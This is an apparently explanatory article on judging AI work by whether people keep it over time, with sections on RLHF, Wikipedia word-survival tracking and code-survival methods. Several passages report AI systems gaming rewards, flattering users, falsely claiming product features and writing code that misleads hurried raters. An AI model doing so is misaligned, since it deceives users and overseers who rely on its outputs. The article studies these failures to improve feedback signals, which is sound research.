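# Durable acceptance as a human feedback signal: judging AI work by how long people keep it

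## What durable acceptance means

Durable acceptance means that people still keep a piece of work after a stated time or number of later edits. The idea applies to anything that people maintain over months or years, such as a program or an encyclopedia. Companies that build AI systems need to tell the systems' good work from the bad so they can train the next model and choose which version of a product to release. Much of the human judgment they rely on, such as a thumbs-up or a keystroke that accepts a suggested line of code, comes within seconds or minutes of the work. Checking whether the line is still there three months later may give better evidence of its quality.

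A *contribution* is work that a person or an AI system adds to something people maintain. *Initial approval* is someone's judgment of the contribution when it arrives. The two examples below show how initial approval differs from durable acceptance.

### A line of code and a sentence in an encyclopedia

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that reads dates from a file. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, shows two lines in grey, and the programmer presses a key to add them to the code. That keystroke is the initial approval of the suggestion, and the programmer may have thought about it for less than a second. Five minutes later, the programmer may have left the lines alone, renamed a variable or deleted both lines.

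The programmer then puts the finished work into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project reviews and then merges or rejects. A colleague reads it and merges it. The merge is also an initial approval, but it covers a larger contribution and comes from someone other than the person who first wanted the code. Much AI work does not get past this review. Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, reports that between 59% and 67% of its cloud agents' pull requests merged in June 2026, with the lower rate for longer conversations.

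Suppose someone checks ninety days after the merge whether the two lines are still in the project. Ninety days is the *waiting period*, the time that has to pass before anyone counts the contribution as kept. If a colleague deleted the lines on day 40, their *survival time* was 40 days. If the whole pull request added 200 lines and 150 remain, its *retention rate* at ninety days is 75%. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a similar measure at Cursor called the "Keep Rate", which is the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Anyone using such a measure has to choose what counts as "remaining". *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares definitions of survival, and under one of them any change to a line ends its survival, even renaming a variable.

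On most Wikipedia articles, an edit becomes public at once, without anyone approving it. For example, an editor might add to an article about a bridge that it opened in 1932, cite a newspaper and save the page. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the edit has presumed consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. A *revert* is an edit that undoes an earlier one and restores the previous state. A volunteer checking new edits for vandalism may glance at the sentence and leave it in place, and that is about as close to initial approval as many edits get.

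After that, other editors open the article to fix a comma or add a paragraph on the bridge's designer. Each of them could have removed the sentence. If it is still there after ten such edits, it has durable acceptance by that standard, even if only a week has passed. On an article that nobody opens, a sentence can last a year without being tested. Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus says editors learn that an edit has consensus "when it sticks, is built upon by others", and above all when others use it or refer to it.

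### How human feedback trains a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its chat models. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers score them with one or more reward signals, and they adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

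People cannot score every response in such a run. Developers therefore collect human judgments on a sample and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. In the usual formulation, training then looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the response that π writes, r is the reward model's score, and the second term is a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The quality of the response appears nowhere in the expression. It enters only through r, which is a prediction of what people would approve.

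In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, using a million labelled examples from the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained a chat model on a combination of scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version with no weight on them. But users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, the model began ending conversations repetitively with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In ordinary conversations, a warm goodbye had tended to go with a satisfied user, but that connection broke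 once training rewarded the goodbye.

OpenAI had a related failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and early tests suggested that users liked the result. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the clicks can be only part of the cause. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in simulated shopping advice, where training on immediate ratings raised buyers' satisfaction but reduced their real benefit.

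Durable acceptance is also a proxy, and the expression above applies with survival in place of hearts. A model trained to produce code people keep could learn to write code that people do not bother to read or are afraid to touch.

### Kept work, returning users, finished tasks and considered approval

The word "retention" causes confusion, because in the software business it usually refers to customers. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on chatbots, defines user retention as the fraction of users who come back k days after joining. For a test group of N new users, of whom S(k) use the chatbot on day k, that is

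R(k) = S(k) / N.

The retention rate of contributions is the share of pieces of work that people keep, while user retention is the share of people who keep using a product. There is no reason for the two to move together. A programmer may delete most of what an assistant writes and still return every morning, because deleting is quicker than typing. Another may get a working script on the first try, keep it for years and never open the product again.

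Whether users return is weak evidence of whether they keep the work. Han and colleagues found that a rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of first-day hearts went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up clicks was 5%, which helped them choose hearts, but few people who chat with Meta AI are maintaining anything there that they could later keep or discard. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a reward model helped a chatbot lose users more slowly, and the more successful training target was whether the conversation would continue, which a chatbot can encourage by being pleasant to talk to.

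OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the account of the sycophantic update, makes some of these distinctions. The company writes that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return, and says that "less time in the product is a sign it worked".

Durable acceptance also differs from task success, which means that the work did what the user needed. A user may delete a script an hour after it correctly converts one batch of files. A function may stay in a program for a year with a bug that nobody has triggered. GitHub runs Copilot's suggestions against test suites, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that the results do not always match what developers prefer. At Cursor, Heule and Katz pair the Keep Rate with a second measure that uses a language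 model to read the user's next message. They treat a pasted error report as a reliable sign of failure and a move to the next feature as a strong sign of success.

Endorsement on reflection is what a person would say about the work after examining it properly and seeing its consequences. It is probably what most people want a feedback signal to capture, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. A maintainer who keeps an ugly module because there is no time to replace it has not endorsed it. Liang and colleagues get somewhat closer to observing it by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Durable acceptance gets closer only to the extent that people had occasion to think about the work they kept.

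### The case for the later signal

Explicit ratings are scarce. On Meta AI, users give a heart to about 0.1% of the model's messages. A software project's history, however, shows whether each merged line of code is still there after ninety days. Tracking this takes care and computing time, but the people whose judgment counts give it in the course of work they would do anyway.

The people who decide whether to keep the work also have a stake in the result. Han and colleagues object to ordinary annotation because hired annotators follow guidelines written in advance and may not want what users want. A maintainer who leaves bad code in place will have to repair it later or explain it to a colleague, which should make the maintainer's judgment more honest than a click. But a person with a stake can also be partisan. An editor on a contested Wikipedia article, for example, may remove accurate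 sentences because they help the other side.

The strongest argument for durable acceptance is that some faults appear only in use. A function that fails on leap years, or that nobody else on the team can understand, may pass its tests and review and cause trouble later. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly check whether the code works when the model produces it. Rahman and colleagues and *Will It Survive?* (2026), another study of agent code after merge, both give this as a reason for following the code further. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis that put maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software.

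GitHub first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code.

### What has to hold for the signal to work

A contribution's survival means nothing if nobody had a real chance to examine it and remove it. Its *exposure* is the number of people who had that chance. Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus lists five ways to read a lack of response to a post: it is correct and needs no comment, it is such nonsense that nobody will bother to reply, nobody read it, nobody understood it, or nobody cares. Only the first is approval. The essay therefore calls silence the weakest form of consensus, and explicit confirmation preferable where a decision affects real people.

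For AI-written code, this condition is getting harder to meet. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor quoting Cursor's usage report, says the share of agent-generated changes that reached a commit (a saved step in the project's history) without a separate manual acceptance step rose from 7% on January 1, 2026 to 36.3% on May 16. Gergely, in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, interprets the increase as developers no longer personally checking the code, though a developer can skip the acceptance step and still read the code in the pull request. But in a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, only 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, so some of the code that survives will have survived because nobody read it.

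Removal must also be practical. On Wikipedia a revert takes a click or two. In a program, a bad function may stay because forty others call it and removing it would be more work than putting up with it. Rules also affect what stays. Wikipedia forbids editors to keep reverting each other, so an objector may have to stop while the disputed text is still up. When editors can't agree, the outcome can depend on which default applies. An article proposed for deletion normally stays, a disputed change within an article commonly gives way to the older version, and contentious material about living people often goes.

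For durable acceptance to be a good signal, removal should usually reflect a fault, but often it does not. Programmers also rename things, reformat files and replace working code because the product has changed. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which up to 15.5% of updates to methods (named blocks of code) were non-essential changes such as renames, and another in which later work on AI-generated files was most often done to extend features. Heule and Katz treat a user's manual changes to an agent's code as a sign that the first answer was weaker. That inference is reasonable within a single task but much less safe over ninety days.

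Finally, the verdict has to come while someone can still use it. Delayed feedback is often about a model that the developer has already replaced. In May 2025 OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o over the preceding year, or about one every ten weeks, so a ninety-day verdict on a response would typically have come after the next version was out. OpenAI began fully rolling back the sycophantic update four days after it began releasing it. A shorter waiting period would produce a verdict sooner, but fewer people would have had the chance to find problems.

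## Deciding whether initial approval is enough

Waiting to see whether people keep an AI's work delays feedback, so it is worth doing only when their first judgment is likely to be wrong. First judgments are often wrong because they depend on a prediction. For example, someone who gives five stars to a chatbot's advice about which television to buy has not yet used the television. They are rating how satisfied they expect to be, and the chatbot's advice has just shaped that expectation.

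Liang and colleagues designed their simulated shopping experiments around this problem. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), raters see a plausible outcome of the advice before giving a judgment.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

The user's *utility*, in this work, is the sum of the benefits that the user gets after the conversation ends, with later benefits counting for less. Nobody can see that total at the end of the conversation, so anyone who rates the advice at that point is estimating it. There are two ways to make the estimate:

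foresight value = E[U(s)], where s comes from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s)], where s comes from a separate model of the world

In both, s is the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and U(s) is the utility the user can expect in that state.

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a cheap television has 8K resolution when it does not. The customer believes it, which raises the foresight value and therefore the rating. Developers can keep the false claim from raising the hindsight value by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot can then raise the hindsight value only by steering the customer towards a better purchase, which is what the developers want.

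### What happened to the simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested this in an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course catalogue. In all three settings, a chatbot advised a customer on three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full table of features, while the customer had to ask. Some entries were blank, so an honest chatbot sometimes had to admit it did not know.

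The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 training examples in which the simulated customer consulted two chatbots and picked the one that gave better service. Under immediate feedback, the customer picked without learning how the purchase turned out. Under "partial hindsight", the customer first learned whether the chosen item met the requirement.

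The researchers scored utility by what the customer ended up with. Suppose a buyer needs 8K resolution and the cheapest suitable TV costs $800. If the buyer pays $1,000 for a different suitable TV, the score is 800/1,000 = 0.8. Buying a TV without 8K scores −1 at any price, and buying nothing scores 0.

They trained the chatbots with two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model to score new answers as the chatbot writes them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the recorded choices between pairs. The results for Llama-2-7B in the shop were as follows, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

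| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they gave nearly the highest possible rating. PPO did more harm than DPO, perhaps because a model that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones that please customers.

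Hindsight turned utility positive, though at 0.18 it was still far from 1. The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. Utility under PPO was 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated them instead of the large one. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

The harm also spread beyond shopping. On HaluEval, a benchmark that asks models to spot made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop, but was 58% after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar shift in the wording of shopping advice. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, but the model made more unverified claims and did more "paltering", or misleading someone with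 true statements.

### The human study

A language model playing a customer may be easier to fool than a person, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

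| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, and a company choosing between them on those ratings would, if anything, have released the worse one. Their second ratings differed by more than a point.

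RLHS, however, simulates outcomes and does not observe retention. In training, a language model supplied the outcome. In the human study, the researchers told participants how an imaginary purchase had turned out, in a session of about five minutes. The choice to keep or return the item comes closest to durable acceptance, but participants made it just after learning the one fact that mattered. A developer who trained on observed retention would have to rely on users to discover such facts for themselves.

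One failure the researchers report shows why that could be hard. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and the table did not specify whether option C did. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A did, so the customer bought A and overpaid by $180. That purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, and the customer has no reason to return it. Hindsight about the item someone chose does not reveal the better item that the chatbot left out. Kept code has the same problem, since a team can be content with a clumsy function for years if nobody has seen a better one.

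### How far ahead a rater has to see

Even a rater who sees an outcome may see only part of it, because a television that works now may break down next year. Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about how much this matters. They assume that the benefit at each step stays between fixed limits, and that each step counts for a constant fraction γ of the one before. They also assume that the rater compares two courses of events that start from the same information and is "Boltzmann-rational", which means the rater sometimes picks the worse one, but less often as the difference in value grows.

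Under these assumptions, a rater who sees enough steps ahead will choose almost exactly as a rater who sees the entire future would. The later events that the rater cannot see can shift the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest benefit − lowest benefit) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of steps the rater sees. This limit shrinks exponentially as N grows. If a step is a month, γ is 0.9 and the monthly benefit can vary by one point, the unseen future can be worth up to 9 points when N is 0. That falls to about 2.5 points at twelve months and 0.2 at thirty-six.

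The theorem gives some support for waiting, but it depends heavily on γ. For work that people expect to rely on for decades, γ is close to 1 and the necessary horizon is very long. The theorem also assumes that the rater sees what happens during the N steps, so it doesn't cover a bug that nobody has triggered.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed the harm that relying on short-term approval can do in a product that then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI said that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

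OpenAI still considers its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

The same kind of judgment then helped the update pass review. Early tests with a small number of users were favourable, but they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Clicks from users had also helped to train the model, so they were a poor way to check it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the question. It sided with the users and later called that the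 wrong decision.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how a company measures long-term satisfaction. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT. Flattery can raise return rates as well as thumbs-up ratings, even though return rates are a later signal.

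An experiment on sycophancy suggests that initial approval can be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to return for similar advice. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. According to Stanford (2026), where the researchers work, participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions to be equally objective. If people cannot tell that a chatbot is flattering them, asking them again a week later may not help much unless they have learned something new, such as how the other person saw the conflict.

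### Wrong answers that passed inspection

The cases so far involve consequences that the rater could not yet see. But people also misjudge answers that are already right or wrong, when checking takes longer than they have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this using 7-billion-parameter models that are small and old by today's standards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

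Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a Python program, which they could run on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct verdicts on the answers from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, and on the programs from an average of 34 tests per problem.

They then trained the models on rewards that imitated human approval. For the passages, they used reward models built from human judgments, including one that used judgments from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, and those tests were easy.

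Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely moved. Raters also became worse at spotting errors:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, raters gave the wrong verdict on 58.5% of answers, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the errors. The trained model's programs were harder to follow, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which even incorrect programs passed. In one comparison, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original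 model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. So the problem was rewarding what a hurried person would approve. Someone who used one of the bad programs every day would probably find the fault, and their later verdict could reflect it, unless colleagues left the code alone because it was hard to read.

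### Accept clicks as a reward

Accepting a suggested line of code takes much less thought than a ten-minute review. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied what these acceptances are useful for. They used records of 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft, who accepted about a fifth of them.

They first used the clicks to decide when Copilot should not show a suggestion. A model that predicted acceptance could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. For about half of the hidden suggestions, Copilot would not have needed to generate the code. The analysis used past records, so it cannot show whether programmers would have worked faster, but it is a sensible use of an immediate signal.

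The researchers then tried using predicted acceptance as a reward for choosing which suggestion to show, with poor results. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and had the model pick the fragment it predicted a programmer was most likely to accept. When the programmer had already written a line or more, the model picked a fragment that ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it picked only the first token, which may be a single word such as "return". Every fragment was the start of a correct solution, but the programmer would have been better off with the whole solution.

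Longer suggestions are less likely to be entirely right. If each line of a five-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, all five are right only about 59% of the time. Offering one line at a time therefore gets more suggestions accepted but helps the programmer less. Mozannar and colleagues caution that their model learned only from suggestions that Copilot chose to show, which may already have been short. GitHub's later experience of tuning for acceptance also suggests that it favors shorter, less helpful suggestions.

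An accept click also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller dataset of 21 programmers, a model using only usage records predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the model was also given the programmer's state of mind, such as whether they were checking the suggestion or thinking about something else.

### When an immediate judgment is enough

Predicted acceptance worked for hiding suggestions because what mattered was whether a programmer wanted the line at that moment, and a click measures that directly. Initial approval is also enough for much other AI work. Someone who asks for a command to rename forty photographs can run it, check the names in the folder, and learn nothing more by waiting ninety days.

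The person judging has to see the result itself, though, not only the AI system's description of it. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed and the user reads nothing else, the user is rating the report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that deception is one of two ways training on human feedback can fail when people see only part of what happened. Waiting might help if the user later discovers what was hidden, but showing the user the test output would be quicker.

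Short work can also be hard to check. The programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters were short, and the raters could run them, but they tried only a few easy cases. Better tests would have caught many of the errors right away. For the passages, the correct verdicts came from several people who judged the answers just after reading them, with no time limit. For work like this, it may be cheaper to pay for more careful raters than to wait for a later verdict.

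An immediate rejection is often more reliable than an immediate approval. A programmer who reports that the code does not run has usually seen it fail, whereas one who approves it may not have found the problem yet. OpenAI's remark about the thumbs-down is consistent with this. However, people also reject accurate answers that they don't want to hear.

Whether initial approval is enough also depends on whether the developer has trained the model to win it. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, first ratings correlated significantly with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, although both groups of participants gave the same kind of rating on the same kind of task. First ratings may therefore be good enough for monitoring a model that has never trained on them, but much less reliable once they become its reward.

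## Tracking a contribution through later edits

Judging a contribution by whether people kept it requires finding it again after others have edited the work around it. A sentence may have moved to another part of the article and lost half its words, and a line of code may be in a renamed file. For about twenty years, researchers have worked on this problem using Wikipedia, which stores the earlier versions of its articles. They had to decide what to count while a word stays in place, and how to recognise the word if it moves or is restored after being deleted.

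### Time, views or revisions

The simplest measure of a contribution's survival is how long it stays in the text. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) tracked 13.5 billion words and punctuation marks through the history of the English Wikipedia and counted how many lasted at least 48 hours.

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, counted views instead. Each time someone opens an article, every word in it gains one "persistent word view", credited to the editor who wrote the word. They reasoned that text has no real value if nobody reads it, and that it is probably valuable if many people have read it and nobody has changed it. Wikipedia's old traffic logs no longer existed, so they estimated the views by taking each article's traffic in spring 2007 and adjusting it for Wikipedia's size and total traffic at earlier dates.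 This assumes that the relative popularity of articles stays fairly stable.

In *A Jury of Your Peers*, Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues (2009) counted "persistent word revisions", the number of revisions (saved versions) of an article that a word survives. They preferred revisions to seconds because a bad word can last for months in an article that people seldom edit. They also chose revisions over views because each revision comes from an active editor, and they treated that editor's work as a critical review of the article.

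The choice matters. Suppose an editor adds one sentence to an article about a village and another to an article about a football club, and other editors eventually delete both.

| | Village | Football club |
|---|---|---|
| Days before deletion | 300 | 10 |
| Views per day | 5 | 2,000 |
| Views of each word | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Later revisions survived | 2 | 40 |

The village sentence lasted 30 times as long, but the football sentence survived 20 times as many revisions and had about 13 times as many views. Time is the worst measure of acceptance here, because hardly anyone had a reason to look at the village sentence.

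View counts and revision counts can also give different results. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. In January 2006, someone deleted the entire text of the popular article "Message". The page stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views, probably because few of its visitors were editors; people edited it only about once every 19 days. A false sentence in that article could have gained many views before anyone likely to fix it saw it.

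Revisions are the better measure of exposure, but an editor who saves a new version has not necessarily read the whole article. In October 2005, a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false statements. An editor removed them the next day but did not restore the introduction, and the article went through five more revisions before someone restored it in February 2006. Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats every word as equally likely to be reviewed, although editors may look at the beginning of an article more often than the end.

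### Following words from one version to the next

All these measures need a record of who wrote each word and when it was present. The documentation for *mw.lib.persistence*, a Python library for this purpose, gives an example in which an article starts as "Apples are red."

1. **Split the text.** The library divides the sentence into six tokens: three words, two spaces and a full stop. Priedhorsky and colleagues discard punctuation, formatting code, capitalisation and very common words. Halfaker and colleagues keep the formatting code, since editors add, review and remove it like any other content.
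2. **Compare each version with the one before.** A second edit changes the sentence to "Apples are blue." The comparison shows that "red" has gone, "blue" is new and everything else is unchanged.
3. **Assign authorship.** The unchanged words still belong to the first editor, and each has now lasted one revision longer. The word "blue" belongs to the second editor.
4. **Check for a revert.** A third edit restores "Apples are red." Compared only with the version before it, "red" would look like a new word by the third editor. The program therefore computes a checksum, a short code derived from the full text, and looks for the same code among recent versions, up to 15 revisions back by default. A match means that the article has returned to an earlier state, so "red" gets its old record back.

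After the third edit, the record for "red" lists revisions 1 and 3, and the record for "blue" lists only revision 2. The first editor starts earning credit for "red" again. The third editor earns none because, as Priedhorsky and colleagues put it, someone who reverts restores value rather than adding it.

An ordinary comparison may show a moved paragraph as one deletion and one addition. Priedhorsky and colleagues avoid this by sorting each version's words before comparing them, so word order makes no difference. But if two editors each added the word "bridge" and someone deletes one instance, the program can't determine whose was deleted, so it picks one at random. This matters little over trillions of word views but could matter a lot in judging a single edit.

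The checksum finds only exact reverts. If an editor restores a deleted paragraph and also corrects a comma, the new version matches no earlier one, and the whole paragraph looks like that editor's work. Priedhorsky et al. and Halfaker et al. both accepted this limitation, citing an earlier finding that 94% of identifiable reverts were exact. But that figure depends on editors mentioning the revert in their comments.

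Flöck and colleagues used a more thorough method called WikiWho, which compares each version with all earlier ones. It matches identical paragraphs first, then identical sentences, and compares individual words only in the remaining text. In an earlier test, it attributed 95% of words to the right author. The researchers found that 14.84% of all revisions fully undid someone's earlier revision and 50.65% partly undid one. The second figure includes small corrections to text that was years old, so it is not a measure of hostile editing. Most undoing was partial, so a program that detects only exact reverts would miss most of it.

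Adler and de Alfaro (2006) also check whether deleted text has been restored in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*. Their program keeps deleted passages and compares new text with them, ignoring matches of fewer than four words. Without that limit, a common phrase in a new sentence could be mistaken for restored text. None of these methods follows text from one article to another, so they credit a moved paragraph to the editor who moved it.

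Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, follows whole sentences through the French Wikipedia, along with elements such as links and references. An edited sentence keeps its identity if it is similar enough to the old one. The distance between sentences a and b is

d(a, b) = 1 − 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where M is the number of matching characters and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the sentences in characters. At a distance of 0.5 or less, Joubert counts b as an update of a. At a greater distance, the old sentence has died and a new one has replaced it.

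Suppose an editor changes "The bridge opened in 1932." to "The bridge opened in 1952." Each sentence has 26 characters and 25 of them match, so the distance is 1 − 50/52, or about 0.04. The sentence counts as kept even though its only factual claim has changed. Word tracking would record the loss of "1932" but still count four of the five words as kept. Checking whether a claim lasted requires comparing the meanings of the two sentences.

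Joubert also excludes reverts and the revisions they undo from the sentence tracking. Together they make up 9% of all revisions. This is reasonable for a study of how editors rewrite each other, since a one-click revert may be a different kind of act from a considered deletion. For feedback on quality, excluding them would be a serious omission because it would remove many of the clearest rejections. The dataset keeps the reverts in a separate table, so a researcher could put them back.

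### Scoring a whole edit

An edit usually adds many words that last for different lengths of time. Halfaker and colleagues score it by taking the logarithm of each word's count of revisions and averaging the results:

score = [log PWR(w₁) + … + log PWR(wₙ)] / n

where PWR(w) is the number of revisions that word w lasted and n is the number of words. Take an edit that added two words, one lasting 1 revision and the other 100. In base-10 logarithms the score is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which corresponds to a typical survival of 10 revisions. The plain average would be 50.5. Halfaker and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but any base leads back to 10 revisions.

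Taking the logarithm of the number of revisions a word survives makes the step from 1 revision to 10 count as much as the step from 10 to 100. This reduces the advantage of words added early in an article's life, which have had more chances to accumulate revisions. To check this, Halfaker and colleagues compared edits with similar numbers of later revisions available, and found the measure about as useful as when they took logarithms over the full sample. But an edit with two words that each lasted 10 revisions can get the same score as an edit with one word that vanished at once and another that lasted 100, so a developer looking for the faulty part of an AI's answer would want to keep the separate counts.

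A score based on added words also gives nothing to an editor who puts an article's sections in a better order or cleans up after a vandal. Adler and de Alfaro therefore use two measures. Their *text longevity* is the share of an edit's new words that survives each later version, on average. If it is 0.9, about 35% of the words remain after ten versions. Their *edit longevity* covers every kind of change, by asking whether an edit moved the article closer to what it later became:

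edit longevity = [d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

Here "before" and "after" are the versions immediately before and after the edit, "later" is a subsequent version, and d is the amount of editing needed to turn one version into another. Adding, removing or moving words increases d, and replacing a word counts as half a change.

Suppose an editor adds a ten-word sentence, so that d(before, after) is 10. If the next editor deletes it, the article returns to its "before" version and the score is (0 − 10)/10 = −1. If the next editor leaves it alone, the score is (10 − 0)/10 = 1. If the next editor replaces all ten words with ten others, the later version is 10 away from "before" but only 5 away from "after", so the score is (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. The first editor still gets some credit for seeing that the article needed a sentence there.

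Adler and de Alfaro average this score over up to three later versions. Their 2006 system measures survival in versions, although Halfaker and colleagues describe them as measuring it in seconds. Adler and de Alfaro considered a time limit but rejected it because articles change at different rates. They also count consecutive saves by one person as a single version, so nobody can build up a record of survival by repeatedly saving the same page. When they calculate an author's reputation from survival, they give more weight to the judgment of later editors with good reputations.

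### Following lines of code

Most of this carries over to software, where projects usually record their commits in a system called Git. A commit's diff lists the lines it adds and removes. Researchers can use these records in several ways to follow a line through later edits.

The crudest method tracks a contribution by line number. If a pull request added line 40 of a file, the program later checks who last changed line 40. But if someone has since added a new line at the top of the file, the original code is now on line 41, and the program checks the wrong line.

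Replaying the diffs avoids this problem. The program goes through the later commits in order and updates the line's position after each one. If a commit inserts three lines above line 40, the program tracks that line as line 43. If a later commit deletes line 43, the program records the original line as deleted in that commit. According to Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller used this method to follow code in 182 projects and checked the results with Git's "blame" command, but did not state how they handled renames and moves.

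Git blame normally starts from the current file and reports the commit that last changed each line. *Reverse blame* starts from an old version, such as the project just after a merge, and reports the last commit that contained each of its lines. If that is the final commit of the study, the line survived. Otherwise the next commit changed or removed it, which researchers can confirm in the diff. Git can also search for renamed files and for moved or copied text. Rahman and colleagues use reverse blame with these searches, and call the method identity tracking because it treats a line as the same line after it moves.

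To test the methods, one of the researchers read the later history of 299 lines without seeing what the programs had reported. The estimates below adjust for how the researchers sampled the lines.

| Method | Reported changes that were real | Real changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Line number | 35.9% | 84.0% |
| Reverse blame without renames and copies | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Identity tracking | 98.7% | 92.8% |

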